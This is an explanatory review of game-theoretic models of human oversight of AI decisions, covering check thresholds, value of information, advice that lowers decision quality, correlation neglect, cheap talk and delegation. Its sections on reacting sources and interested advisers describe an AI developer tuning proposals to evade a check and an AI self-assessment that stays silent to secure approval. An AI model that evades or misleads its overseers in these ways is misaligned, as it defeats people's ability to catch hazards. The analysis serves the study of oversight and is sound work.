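# Advice-seeking and information-gathering in human oversight of AI: game-theoretic models

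## What choices does an overseer of AI decisions face?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as a "deliberate human activity" that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI for a particular job. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it.

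Game theory and the economics of information deal with a narrower part of this, a single decision about a single proposal. An AI proposes a diagnosis, a line of code or an action. The overseer, the person or body with authority over the proposal, must decide whether to approve, change or block it. A possible adviser usually knows more about the proposal than the overseer does. This adviser may be a human expert, a second AI, or the AI that made the proposal.

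### Who oversees, and who knows more

Clinicians are a familiar example. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), an AI system takes the patient's history but may not offer a diagnosis or treatment plan. A physician must review the case before any such advice reaches the patient. She works from the AI's account of an interview she did not attend, but she can contact the patient herself if the findings look weakly supported.

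Operators of software agents are in a similar position, with less time per decision. Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, asks its user for permission before it takes certain actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests. The company, which has an interest in the product, found that a mode with fewer interruptions did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. It made that mode the default on several plans.

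At a higher level, a company safety board reviews management's proposals to release whole models. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the company addresses safety concerns. OpenAI says company leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations, so at least some of the committee's information comes from the people whose release it may delay. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell Fortune (2025) whether it had ever halted a release. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), he later testified in court that the committee had used its power to delay.

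Regulators write rules for other overseers and also act as overseers themselves. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must be designed so that a person can disregard, override or reverse their output, or stop them altogether (the current wording is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). Amendments summarised in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) delayed this duty for many such systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. Such a regulator has less direct contact with the system than a clinician or programmer does, and relies heavily on what companies test and disclose.

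A legal right to intervene is of little use to an overseer without knowledge. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power over the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. Statutes and company charters can confer the causal power. Most of the models deal with the knowledge and what an overseer must give up to get it.

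### The options and the order of moves

The overseer can approve or block at once. She can also gather information directly first by running her own check, such as a test, a search or a reading of the record, which takes time or other resources. She can consult an adviser, and she defers if she then follows the recommendation without running her own check. Finally, she can delegate, which means giving the adviser the decision and losing the power to overrule it. Deference and delegation may look identical from outside because the adviser's choice prevails in both cases, but an overseer who defers can still change her mind after she hears the recommendation.

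In a typical model, chance first determines whether the proposal is hazardous, and the AI or the adviser learns something about it. The overseer then decides whether to check or to ask, sees the result, and approves or blocks the proposal, after which the losses follow. Modellers vary this sequence, which can change the results considerably. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), for example, the AI chooses between acting and asking while the human simultaneously chooses between trusting and overseeing, and the human cannot override an AI that has chosen to act.

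### When to approve and when to block

In a running example with invented round numbers, a proposal is hazardous with probability 5%. Approving a hazardous proposal causes a loss of 100. Blocking a safe one causes a loss of 10, because its benefit is lost. Approving a safe proposal or blocking a hazardous one causes no loss.

The 5% is the overseer's prior belief, the probability she assigns before she sees any evidence about this particular proposal. To compare her options she works out the expected loss of each, which is every possible loss multiplied by its probability and then added up:

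- Approving unchecked: 0.05 × 100 = 5.
- Blocking unchecked: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5.

So she should approve. More generally, if p is the probability of a hazard, the expected loss is 100p from approving and 10(1 − p) from blocking. These are equal when p is 1/11, or about 9.1%, so she should block when p is higher than that and approve when it is lower.

Pauker and Kassirer developed a medical version of this rule for deciding whether to treat a patient who may be ill. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. If we replace treatment with blocking and set B = 100 and H = 10, the threshold is again 1/11, or 9.1%. They also note that the formula requires the probabilities and losses to be independent, and that its thresholds have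 often seemed implausibly far from those at which clinicians act. So 9.1% is the threshold at which an overseer with these losses should block, but it may not predict well when she does.

The default when the overseer does nothing also matters. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a "gate", where nothing proceeds without a human's approval, from a "switch", where the system proceeds unless a human steps in. An overseer who never reviews proposals in effect blocks them all with a gate, at an expected loss of 9.5 per proposal, and approves them all with a switch, at an expected loss of 5. If hazards were more common, say 20% of proposals, the expected loss would be 8 with the gate and 20 with the switch.

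### What a check is worth

Now suppose the overseer has its own check, which flags 80% of hazardous proposals and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, 50 are hazardous and 950 are safe, and the check sorts them as follows.

| | Hazardous | Safe | Total | Share hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 | 29.6% |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 | 1.2% |
| All proposals | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

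The last column shows the overseer's posterior beliefs, her probabilities of a hazard after she has seen the result. Bayes' rule gives these from her prior beliefs. For a flagged proposal, it divides the probability of both a hazard and a flag by the probability of a flag: (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.04/0.135, or 29.6%.

That is above 9.1%, so she should block flagged proposals, even though 95 of the 135 are safe. She should approve unflagged proposals, which have a 1.2% chance of being hazardous. Over the 1,000 proposals, she approves 10 hazards, at a loss of 100 each, and blocks 95 safe proposals, at a loss of 10 each. The total loss is 1,950, or 1.95 per proposal. Without the check, she would have approved everything, at an expected loss of 5 per proposal. The difference of 3.05 is the value of information, which is how much the information lowers the expected loss before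 counting any loss from obtaining it. She should run the check if doing so adds less than 3.05 to the loss per proposal. A perfect check would reduce the expected loss from 5 to zero, so 5 is the most that any information about the proposal can be worth.

People find this kind of inference hard. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 24 experienced physicians how likely colon cancer was after a positive screening test, and gave them all a prevalence of 0.3%, a detection rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 3%. Their answers ranged from 1% to 99%; the correct answer is about 5%. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* reports that 16 of another 24 physicians found the correct answer when given the figures as counts. However, *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis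 in which counts raised the share of correct answers only from 4% to 24%.

A check has value only if its result can change the decision, and whether it can depends on the prior. An overseer who runs the check and obeys it has an expected loss of 20p for missed hazards plus (1 − p) for false alarms, or 1 + 19p. Below the 9.1% threshold she would otherwise have approved, at 100p, so the check is worth 81p − 1. That falls to zero at p = 1/81, about 1.2%. Above the threshold she would otherwise have blocked, at 10(1 − p), so the check is worth 9 − 29p, which reaches zero at about 31%. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes the same pair of limits for doctors, who should leave the patient untreated below the lower one, treat without testing above the upper one, and test in between. The check is worth most, about 6.4, exactly at the 9.1% threshold, where the overseer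 is most torn. (A recommendation from the AI shifts her belief before she decides whether to check, and so changes what the check is worth.)

The 97% approval rate in Claude Code could mean that users have stopped reading the proposals, but the rate alone is not enough to establish this. If hazards were rarer than one in 81 and the losses were the same as in the running example, a careful overseer using this check should also approve everything, even flagged proposals.

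### When the source of information reacts

All of this assumes that the check's error rates stay the same whatever the overseer does, which makes it what game theorists call a decision problem. In a game, another party has its own aims and acts on what it expects the overseer to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry illustrates the difference with a river crossed by three bridges, one safe, one under falling rocks and one full of cobras. A traveller who knows the odds picks the safe bridge, but a fugitive with an armed pursuer waiting on the far bank cannot simply do the same, because the pursuer expects that choice.

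Suppose the developer of the AI in the running case learns what the check looks for and adjusts the proposals until the check flags only 40% of the hazardous ones. The overseer now misses 30 hazards in 1,000 proposals. Her expected loss rises from 1.95 to 3.95, and the value of the check drops from 3.05 to 1.05. If the detection rate fell to 10%, the same as the false alarm rate, a flag would carry no information and the check would be worth nothing. An overseer who expects this might redesign the check or stop using it, and the developer might respond again.

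To find where such a chain of responses could settle, theorists look for an equilibrium. This is a set of strategies, with beliefs that fit them, in which no party gains by changing its strategy alone. Suppose the developer's adjustments have lowered the true share of hazards among flagged cases to 20 in 115, or 17.4%, but the overseer still takes a flag to mean a 29.6% chance of hazard. Blocking is still the right response, but this is not an equilibrium because the overseer's belief does not fit the developer's strategy.

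A lone, rational decision-maker can never lose from free information, since she can always ignore it, but a player in a game can. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) shows this with the example of two firms that choose how much to produce. For illustration, suppose production is free and the price is 12 minus total output. If the firms choose simultaneously, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm moves first and its rival sees the choice, the first makes 6, the rival's best reply is 3, and the rival earns only 9. The rival earns 7 less because the leader knows that the rival will see its choice and cannot credibly ignore it. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) notes that better recall may also hurt a player in a two-player game, though never a lone decision-maker.

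Research on expert advice is divided in the same way. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) describes a Bayesian tradition, which treats an expert's stated opinion as honest data and tries to determine how far to trust it, and a game-theoretic tradition, in which the expert chooses a message for its effect. Only the game-theoretic tradition allows for advice distorted by the adviser's own interests. However, its models make the strong assumption that both sides agree on the possible states of the world and on how likely each observation is in each state. For a new AI system, an overseer may have no agreed probabilities to use.

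Economists and political scientists wrote much of this theory about firms, courts and legislatures, where managers receive reports from their divisions, judges hear interested parties, and chambers rely on specialist committees. Models made for AI oversight are recent. Unlike the running case, *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives each side private information, the AI about the quality of its proposal and the human about what she wants.

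## When is it worth checking after the AI has given its advice?

An overseer often gets the AI's advice before she decides whether to investigate. Suppose the AI in the running example attaches a self-assessment to every proposal. It flags 80% of the hazardous proposals and none of the safe ones, and the overseer knows these rates.

Out of 1,000 proposals, the AI flags 40. All 40 are hazardous, so she blocks them without checking. Of the other 960, 10 are hazardous, or about 1%. Her own check is useful only when more than 1/81 of the proposals (about 1.2%) are hazardous, so it wouldn't help here. If she ran it anyway, it would flag 103 proposals, but only 8 of them (7.8%) would be hazardous, so she would still approve all 103.

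She is right to stop checking if the self-assessment is as good as she believes. Her average loss from the 10 missed hazards is 1 per proposal, compared with 1.95 when she relied on her own check alone.

But if the AI never flags anything, the overseer takes each silence as good news, skips the check and approves every proposal. Her loss is 5 per proposal, the same as with no oversight, while an overseer who ignored the AI and ran the check would lose 1.95. Someone who reviews many proposals might become suspicious, because a self-assessment with the stated accuracy would produce no flags in 100 proposals only about 1.7% of the time. A safety board that reviews a few model releases a year sees too few cases to notice the problem this way.

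### Better for the overseer, worse for the decision

Checks also take effort. Suppose the effort of the overseer's check is equivalent to 2 units of loss. Without the AI, the check is still worth running because it prevents 3.05 units of loss. She then loses 1.95 from wrong decisions and 2 from effort, or 3.95 in total.

Now suppose she gets a weaker self-assessment, which flags half of the hazardous proposals and none of the safe ones. Of the 975 proposals it doesn't flag, 25 are hazardous, or 2.6%. At that probability the check saves only about 1.1, so she stops running it. She then misses 25 hazards in 1,000 proposals and loses an average of 2.5 per proposal.

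Her total loss has fallen from 3.95 to 2.5, but the loss from wrong decisions has risen from 1.95 to 2.5. She is better off, and whoever bears the consequences of her decisions is worse off. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, separate these two quantities. Their "gross utility" is the expected payoff of the final decision, or decision quality. Their "net utility" is what remains after the cost of gathering information, or the overseer's net benefit. They concentrate on decision quality because organisations often judge decisions separately from the effort behind them, which the decision-maker bears privately and others can hardly observe. (Whether pay can make her keep checking is a question for a later section.)

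### Rational inattention

An overseer usually chooses how long to read, which tests to run and what to look for, so a model with a single check that takes a fixed amount of effort is crude. Economists model the overseer's kind of choice with rational inattention, a theory that began with Christopher Sims's work. The decision-maker can choose any test, but tests that remove more uncertainty take more effort.

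The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log p, summed over the possible states, where p is the probability of each. It is zero when she is certain and highest when every state is equally likely. A test costs k × (entropy before − average entropy after), where k is the price of information.

In the running case, a 5% chance of a hazard has an entropy of 0.199, using natural logarithms, compared with 0.693 for a coin toss. If the check raises a flag, the chance of a hazard rises to 29.6% and the overseer becomes less certain, with an entropy of 0.608. If it raises no flag, her entropy drops to 0.063. The expected entropy after the check is 0.137, so on average the check removes a little under a third of her uncertainty.

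Chen and colleagues also allow any other concave measure of uncertainty, Φ. A test that moves the overseer from belief μ to one of several beliefs ν, depending on the result, then costs Φ(μ) minus the average of Φ(ν). In their model, the AI's advice comes first and shifts her belief. She then chooses the test that maximises her net benefit, sees the result and acts.

### When advice can lower decision quality

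Let G(μ) be the decision quality that results when the overseer starts from belief μ and chooses her test in this way. Before the advice her belief is μ₀. Message y from the AI arrives with probability α_y and moves her to μ_y. These new beliefs must average out to the old one, so Σ α_y μ_y = μ₀. The advice does no harm to decision quality if

Σ α_y G(μ_y) ≥ G(μ₀).

Chen and colleagues prove that this holds for all possible advice and all starting beliefs exactly when G is convex. Convexity means that, on a graph of decision quality against belief, a straight line between any two points on the curve never runs below the curve. If the curve bulges upward somewhere, advice with only two possible messages can move the overseer's belief to one side of the bulge or the other, which lowers decision quality on average. The curve can bulge because she chooses tests for her own net benefit, so she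 may investigate thoroughly when torn but stop once advice has made her somewhat more confident.

With only two possible states, such as hazardous and safe, they prove that G is convex whatever the available actions and payoffs. A belief is then a single number between 0 and 1. If the overseer's initial belief is in the range where testing is worthwhile, she tests until her belief reaches one of two fixed endpoints, and decision quality follows a straight line between them. Outside that range, she acts at once. Replacing parts of a convex curve with such straight lines leaves it convex.

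Yet decision quality fell in the running case, which has two states. The theorem assumes that the overseer can gather any amount of evidence, including a very small amount at very low cost. The overseer in the running case has only one check, which costs 2 whatever she already believes, so she drops it entirely once her remaining doubt no longer justifies that cost. The two-state guarantee therefore does not apply to an overseer whose only option is a fixed suite of tests or a full day with an expert.

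### The two-state model of Boyacı and colleagues

An earlier, narrower result is consistent with the two-state theorem. *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) models a person who says yes or no to a case that is either good or bad. Her payoff is 1 for either kind of correct answer, minus k for each nat of entropy she removes by investigating. She investigates only if her belief that the case is good lies between 1/(e^(1/k) + 1) and e^(1/k)/(e^(1/k) + 1). When k is 1, these limits are 26.9% and 73.1%, and if she investigates, she is right 73.1% of the time, wherever in that range she started.

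They prove that input from an accurate but incomplete machine never lowers her overall accuracy, although it can increase one type of error. Suppose a quarter of proposals are good and k is 1. Without the machine, she rejects everything unread and is right 75% of the time. If a machine identifies two thirds of the bad proposals with certainty, half of all proposals remain, and half of those are good, so she investigates them. Her overall accuracy rises to 86.6%, but she now approves bad proposals in 6.7% of all cases, up from zero.

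That could matter to an employer who weighs errors differently than she does. If the employer considered approving a bad proposal ten times as harmful as rejecting a good one, its loss would rise from 25 to about 74 per 100 proposals, even though she made fewer errors. She also works harder than before. *Human and Machine* finds that this extra effort arises when the person is most constrained, for instance by time pressure or multitasking.

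Boyacı and colleagues show that accuracy still improves if the human partly distrusts the machine, if the machine makes errors at known rates, and in a symmetric case with a third, "moderate" state. However, their proof requires the human's beliefs to average out to the prior. An overseer who believes an AI that is always silent does not meet this condition, because she estimates the probability of a hazard at about 1% every time, while the true rate is 5%.

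### How three states can make accurate advice harmful

When there are three possible states, advice can lower decision quality even if it is perfectly accurate and the overseer reasons without error. In the main example from Chen and colleagues, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 1 if the patient's condition is mild, −3 if it makes treatment harmful, and 3 if it is severe. Not treating is worth 0. Testing reduces the doctor's payoff by the amount of entropy (uncertainty about the condition) it removes.

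Without the AI, the doctor pays 0.244 for tests, which let her treat most of the severe patients, many of the mild ones and very few of those whom treatment would harm. When she has the AI, it tells her without error whether the condition is severe. The table shows what each group contributes to decision quality.

| Patient's state | Share of patients | Value of treating | Treated without AI | Contribution without AI | Contribution with AI |
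|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 30% | 1 | 44.5% | 0.133 | 0 |
| Harmed by treatment | 60% | −3 | 1.4% | −0.026 | 0 |
| Severe | 10% | 3 | 85.6% | 0.257 | 0.300 |
| Total | 100% | | | 0.364 | 0.300 |

With the AI, she stops testing and treats every severe patient and nobody else. Decision quality falls 17.6%, from 0.364 to 0.300, but her net benefit rises from 0.120 to 0.300 because she no longer has testing costs.

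Before the advice, tests helped her find both the severe and the mild patients. Once the AI has picked out the severe ones, testing can only help her find mild patients to treat, who make up a third of the remainder. A perfect test would gain her 0.333 on average but cost 0.637, and cheaper, partial tests also cost more than they gain. So she doesn't test, and the mild patients lose more than the others gain.

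When the cost of testing is based on entropy, advice never lowers the overseer's net benefit. Chen and colleagues construct a case using a different measure of uncertainty, the Gini index, in which advice reduces decision quality from 1.113 to 0.863 and net benefit from 0.629 to 0.496. The overseer cannot avoid this loss by ignoring the advice, as a lone decision-maker normally could, because the cost of a test depends on what she believes before running it. On average, the test she would have chosen without the advice costs more once she has received the advice.

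### Attention drawn to low-stakes cases

Advice can also redirect an overseer's attention without ending her investigation. In a second example, a triage worker sorts cases into three high-stakes classes, where a correct answer earns 30, and one routine class, where it earns 5. The penalty for gathering information is very high (k = 100), so the worker relies mostly on prior probabilities, which are 62% for the routine class and about 12.7% for each of the others.

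Without the AI, the worker never answers "routine". Always answering "routine" would earn 0.62 × 5 = 3.1, while always naming the same high-stakes class would earn 3.8. The worker spends all their attention telling the three high-stakes classes apart and scores 4.594 on average.

The AI then gives a rough signal, which raises the probability of "routine" to 70% in 80% of cases and lowers it to 30% in the other 20%. When "routine" looks more likely, the worker chooses it 85% of the time and spends less effort on the other classes. The score in those cases is 3.593, but it would have been 3.627 if the worker had kept comparing only the high-stakes classes. The overall average falls to 4.567, while the worker's net benefit rises from 4.192 to 4.349.

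The loss is only 0.6%, so its mechanism matters more than its size. The example needs at least four classes with unequal stakes. Chen and colleagues prove that, under entropy costs, advice never lowers decision quality in a sorting task of this kind with three classes, or with any number of classes if all correct answers are worth the same. These guarantees don't cover the doctor's problem because she has three states to consider but only two actions.

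### More informative advice can hurt before it helps

When some advice lowers decision quality, better advice eventually solves the problem, but quality may fall first. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever harmful advice exists, there is a path of steadily more informative advice along which decision quality first drops and then rises.

In the doctor's case, decision quality can fall while the AI's advice becomes more informative. At first the AI gives no advice. It then tells the doctor, for a growing share of patients, whether the condition is severe, and decision quality falls steadily from 0.364 to 0.300. After that, the AI gives the complete diagnosis for a growing share of patients, and quality rises again. It returns to 0.364 when about 21% of patients receive a complete diagnosis and reaches 0.600 when all of them do. A developer who tracked only the information in the AI's advice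 would see steady improvement and miss the fall in decision quality.

Advice that is easier to understand can have the same effect. In an extension of the model, the overseer must also spend effort interpreting what the AI tells her. In one numerical example, her decision quality is 3.71 without the AI and 3.47 when interpreting its advice takes no effort. Quality falls slightly further, to 3.45, when interpretation is somewhat difficult, because she takes less from the advice but still does little testing of her own. When interpretation is difficult enough, she ignores the AI and resumes her own investigation, and quality returns to 3.71. Clearer explanations may therefore make an overseer's work easier without improving her decisions.

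These results show that a careful overseer can make worse decisions after good advice. The effect persists under small changes to the numbers in the two main examples, but the results don't show how common it is. Chen and colleagues recommend that organisations log follow-up tests, reviews of records and searches as well as final decisions. An audit of the doctor's decisions alone would show that their quality had fallen, but not that she had stopped testing.

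### Counting the same evidence twice

The overseers in these models correctly combine the AI's advice with their own information, but real people may not (a later section covers the experiments). *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies one such mistake, correlation neglect, in which a person treats the AI's advice as independent of what she knows, although both rest partly on the same evidence.

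They illustrate the value of independent evidence with a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. A flag from either one raises the probability of disease to 6.5%. Flags from both raise it to 83.1% if their errors are independent. If the AI has instead read the same scan as the doctor and merely reproduces her reading, its flag adds no information and the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who neglects this overlap believes it is 83.1%.

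Their main model concerns an unknown quantity that a person must estimate, with a loss equal to the squared error. Each source of information has a precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The prior has precision τ₀, the person's own information τ_H and the AI's advice τ_A. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A, the expected loss of a person who neglects the overlap is

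1/T + 2λτ_A/T².

The first term is her loss if the sources really were independent. The second is the penalty for overlap, which combines the smaller amount of new information with the damage from double counting. Without the AI her loss is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H), so the advice always helps if less than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with hers. If more than half does, the advice helps only when τ_A exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), and an AI below that threshold makes her estimates worse.

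The following table applies these formulas to an overlap of 60%, with τ₀ and τ_H both equal to 1. A "correct" person allows for the overlap.

| Precision of the AI | Person alone | Person with AI, neglecting overlap | Person with AI, correct | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.492 | 0.833 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 | 0.500 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.397 | 0.400 |

The weakest AI makes the person do slightly worse. With the middle one, the person and AI together do better than either alone. The strongest AI does better alone than a person who uses its advice but neglects the overlap. If the overlap is above 75% in this example, a person who neglects it never does better than the better of the two working alone.

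Amin and colleagues conclude that if people do not learn to use AI better, replacing them eventually becomes the best choice as AI improves. That conclusion depends on correlation neglect, since a person who allowed for the overlap between their own information and the AI's would always do at least as well as the AI alone. It also depends on the AI's decisions serving the same goal as the person's, which an overseer of a possibly unsafe system cannot take for granted.

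Correlation neglect also makes the person undervalue any further check, because she overestimates her accuracy. With the weakest AI in the table, she believes her expected loss is 1/2.2, or 0.455, when it is really 0.504. She thinks the advice has made her more accurate, although it has made her less so. The source she checks also matters. A physician who checks an AI's diagnosis by rereading the AI's own summary of the interview gets little new evidence, and may count it as confirmation. If she contacts the patient, she gets evidence that has not passed through the AI.

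### Unknown accuracy and advice that reacts

All of these models assume that the overseer knows how accurate the AI is. Even the person who neglects overlap knows the precision of each source. But the overseer of a new AI system may not know how accurate the system's self-assessments are.

A small doubt about the AI's self-assessment can be enough to make a free check worthwhile again. In the running case, suppose the overseer thinks that the self-assessment either has the stated accuracy or is always silent. If she puts the chance that it is always silent above about 5%, the probability of a hazard after silence rises above 1/81, and a free check is worth running. If the check costs 2, however, that chance must exceed about 66%. She could therefore rationally skip the check even if she thought the self-assessment was probably always silent.

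This calculation considers only the proposal in front of her. Over many proposals, she also learns from her checks how reliable the AI is, so a check that cannot change the current decision may improve later ones. This learning can be slow. Her check would flag 10.7% of the proposals passed in silence by a truthful AI, and 13.5% of those passed by an AI that is silent about everything. She would need about 500 checks to distinguish that difference clearly from chance.

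The models also take the AI's advice as fixed, so its error rates do not depend on whether the overseer checks, and the AI gains nothing from her approval. In the running case, an AI that did want approval could exploit her practice of ending the investigation when she hears nothing. Economists have begun to study advisers whose audience can check their advice. *Recommendations with Costly Verification* (2026) models a recommender whose consumers can verify its recommendations, some more easily than others. It also describes work by Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025) on a sender who gathers information to persuade an audience that can check facts. They found that easier fact-checking makes the sender's best public message coarser, so an overseer who gains an easier check may receive less detailed advice.

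## What will an adviser with interests of its own reveal?

The self-assessment in the previous section had fixed error rates. Suppose instead that the AI's developer chooses what to tell the overseer and profits from every approval, even of hazardous proposals. The developer loses nothing by calling a proposal safe, and the overseer can't verify the statement. Economists call such advice cheap talk.

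Here the word "safe" carries no information. If one message led to approval more often than another, the developer would send it about every proposal, safe or hazardous, so it would give the overseer no reason to change her mind. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) gives this argument for an official who always wants a politician to take a higher action. If they meet only once, every equilibrium is uninformative, which economists call "babbling". The overseer must rely on her prior belief. If 5% of proposals are hazardous, she approves them all and loses an average of 5 per proposal. If 30% are, she blocks them all and loses an average of 7.

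An adviser with interests of its own can be useful if the overseer is able to check part of what it proposes. In *Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025), a proposal has several dimensions and the overseer can inspect one before she decides. The adviser tells her which dimensions are strongest, and she inspects one of those. For example, a developer might say which of five safety properties its system does best on. It has no reason to name a weaker one, since the overseer would then inspect that one instead. She sees how well the system does on its best property and learns that it does no better on the other four.

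### What a partly aligned adviser can say

Most advisers share some of the overseer's aims. In the standard model of this situation, published in 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel assume that the adviser has a fixed bias and that both sides know what it is.

Suppose an overseer must decide how many people may use a new system in a trial. The best number for her, x, is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1 million. Only the adviser knows x. If she chooses a trial of size a, her loss is (a − x)², with a and x in millions. The adviser's loss is (a − x − b)², so its ideal trial is larger than hers by b. If b is 0.1, it wants 100,000 more users than she does.

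The adviser cannot credibly tell her the exact value of x. If she took its number at face value, it would report x + 0.1, and if she subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, it would report x + 0.2. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) shows that no equilibrium reveals x exactly, because whatever rule she used to decode the number, the adviser could send the one that belongs to a slightly higher x.

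Coarse messages can be credible because they force the adviser to exaggerate by a lot or not at all. Suppose it can say only "small", when x is below some cut t, or "large", when x is above it. After "small" she chooses the middle of the lower range, t/2, and after "large" the middle of the upper range, (1 + t)/2. For both messages to be honest, an adviser who sees x exactly at the cut must be indifferent between these two trials. Its ideal size, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between them:

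t + b = (1 + 2t)/4, which gives t = 1/2 − 2b.

When b is 0.1, the cut is at 0.3. The overseer allows 150,000 users after the adviser says "small" and 650,000 after it says "large". At the cut, the adviser would like 400,000, which is 250,000 from either. It prefers the small trial when x is below the cut and the large one when x is above it, so it has no reason to lie. The overseer's expected loss is 0.031, compared with 0.083 (1/12) if she had no advice and chose 500,000.

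With more messages, the same condition has to hold at every cut. It requires each range to be longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N messages, the lowest range has length (1 − 2N(N − 1)b)/N, so N messages are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 0.1, two messages satisfy this (0.4) and three do not (1.2). Once b reaches 1/4, even two are impossible and the advice is uninformative. The overseer's expected loss with N messages is

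1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what she would lose if all N ranges were equally long. The second is the extra loss from their unequal lengths.

The ranges get longer as x rises, so the adviser is most precise when it recommends a small trial, which goes against its own interest. An overseer can therefore learn more from a developer's proposal to hold back than from a proposal to go ahead.

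The adviser is also worse off because it lacks credibility. Its expected loss is always the overseer's plus b², or 0.041 in this example, but it would lose only 0.01 if it could prove x to her. Both would therefore prefer the most informative equilibrium, the one with the most messages, but they are not guaranteed to reach it. There is always also an equilibrium in which she ignores everything the adviser says.

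### Handing over the decision

If the overseer delegates, the adviser always chooses x + b and the overseer loses b². When b is 0.1, that loss is 0.01, about a third of what she loses by consulting the adviser. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that someone with authority should delegate to a better-informed agent rather than just consult it, as long as their conflict of interest is small relative to her uncertainty. The table compares the options in the trial example.

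| Bias b | Credible messages | Loss when consulting | Loss when delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.013 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.026 | 0.0064 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.035 | 0.014 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Delegation does better than consultation in every row where the adviser has at least two credible messages. It uses everything the adviser knows, though for goals slightly different from hers, while consultation loses most of that knowledge. For biases between 0.25 and about 0.29, she should delegate even though she could learn nothing from the adviser's advice.

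This works only if she cannot take the decision back. If she could, she would see the adviser choose x + 0.1, work out x and cut the trial by 100,000 users. The adviser would expect this and go back to saying only "small" or "large". So in this model, she cannot get the same result by keeping the final say and planning to defer. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the person in charge worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. The right to override an AI, which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, may therefore leave overseers with worse information.

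Limiting the adviser's choice is a better compromise here than keeping the right to reverse it. Ottaviani, following earlier work by Holmström, finds that the best limit lets the adviser pick any size up to 1 − b. A cap of 900,000 users lowers the overseer's loss from 0.01 to 0.0087. She has to know the bias to set the cap correctly, and she has to leave the decision alone afterwards.

### Unknown bias and lopsided losses

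The case for delegation weakens when the overseer is unsure of the adviser's bias. Ottaviani considers an adviser who is equally likely to want 0.1 too much or 0.1 too little. The overseer's loss from delegating is still 0.01. But if she consults this adviser, she can follow any recommendation between 0.1 and 0.9 exactly, because the average error is zero. She treats recommendations outside that range as 0.1 or 0.9. The adviser has no reason to exaggerate, and the overseer's loss is 0.0087, so consultation is now better than delegation.

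A developer's bias, however, usually has an obvious direction and an uncertain size. Ottaviani conjectures that delegation remains better when the uncertainty is around a small upward bias. But this depends on how large the bias could be. Her expected loss under delegation is the average of b², so a small chance of a very large bias can account for most of it. Suppose the bias is 0.1 with probability 90% and 1 with probability 10%. Her expected loss from delegation is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109, which is worse than deciding alone. If she caps the trial at 750,000 users, the loss falls to about 0.025. When an AI's aims are uncertain, most of the benefit of delegating to it may come from the limits on what it is permitted to do.

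Squared losses also penalise a trial that is too large as much as one that is too small by the same amount. Suppose instead that overshooting is k times as harmful to the overseer as undershooting, and that the adviser does not share this concern. Delegation always overshoots, so her loss from it is kb². If she decides alone, she can choose smaller trials, and her loss is k/(3(1 + √k)²). When b is 0.1, deciding alone is better than delegation once k exceeds about 23. In the running example, approving a hazard was ten times as bad as blocking a safe proposal, and delegation would still be better at k = 10. If the feared outcome is a catastrophe, k could be in the thousands, far above that threshold.

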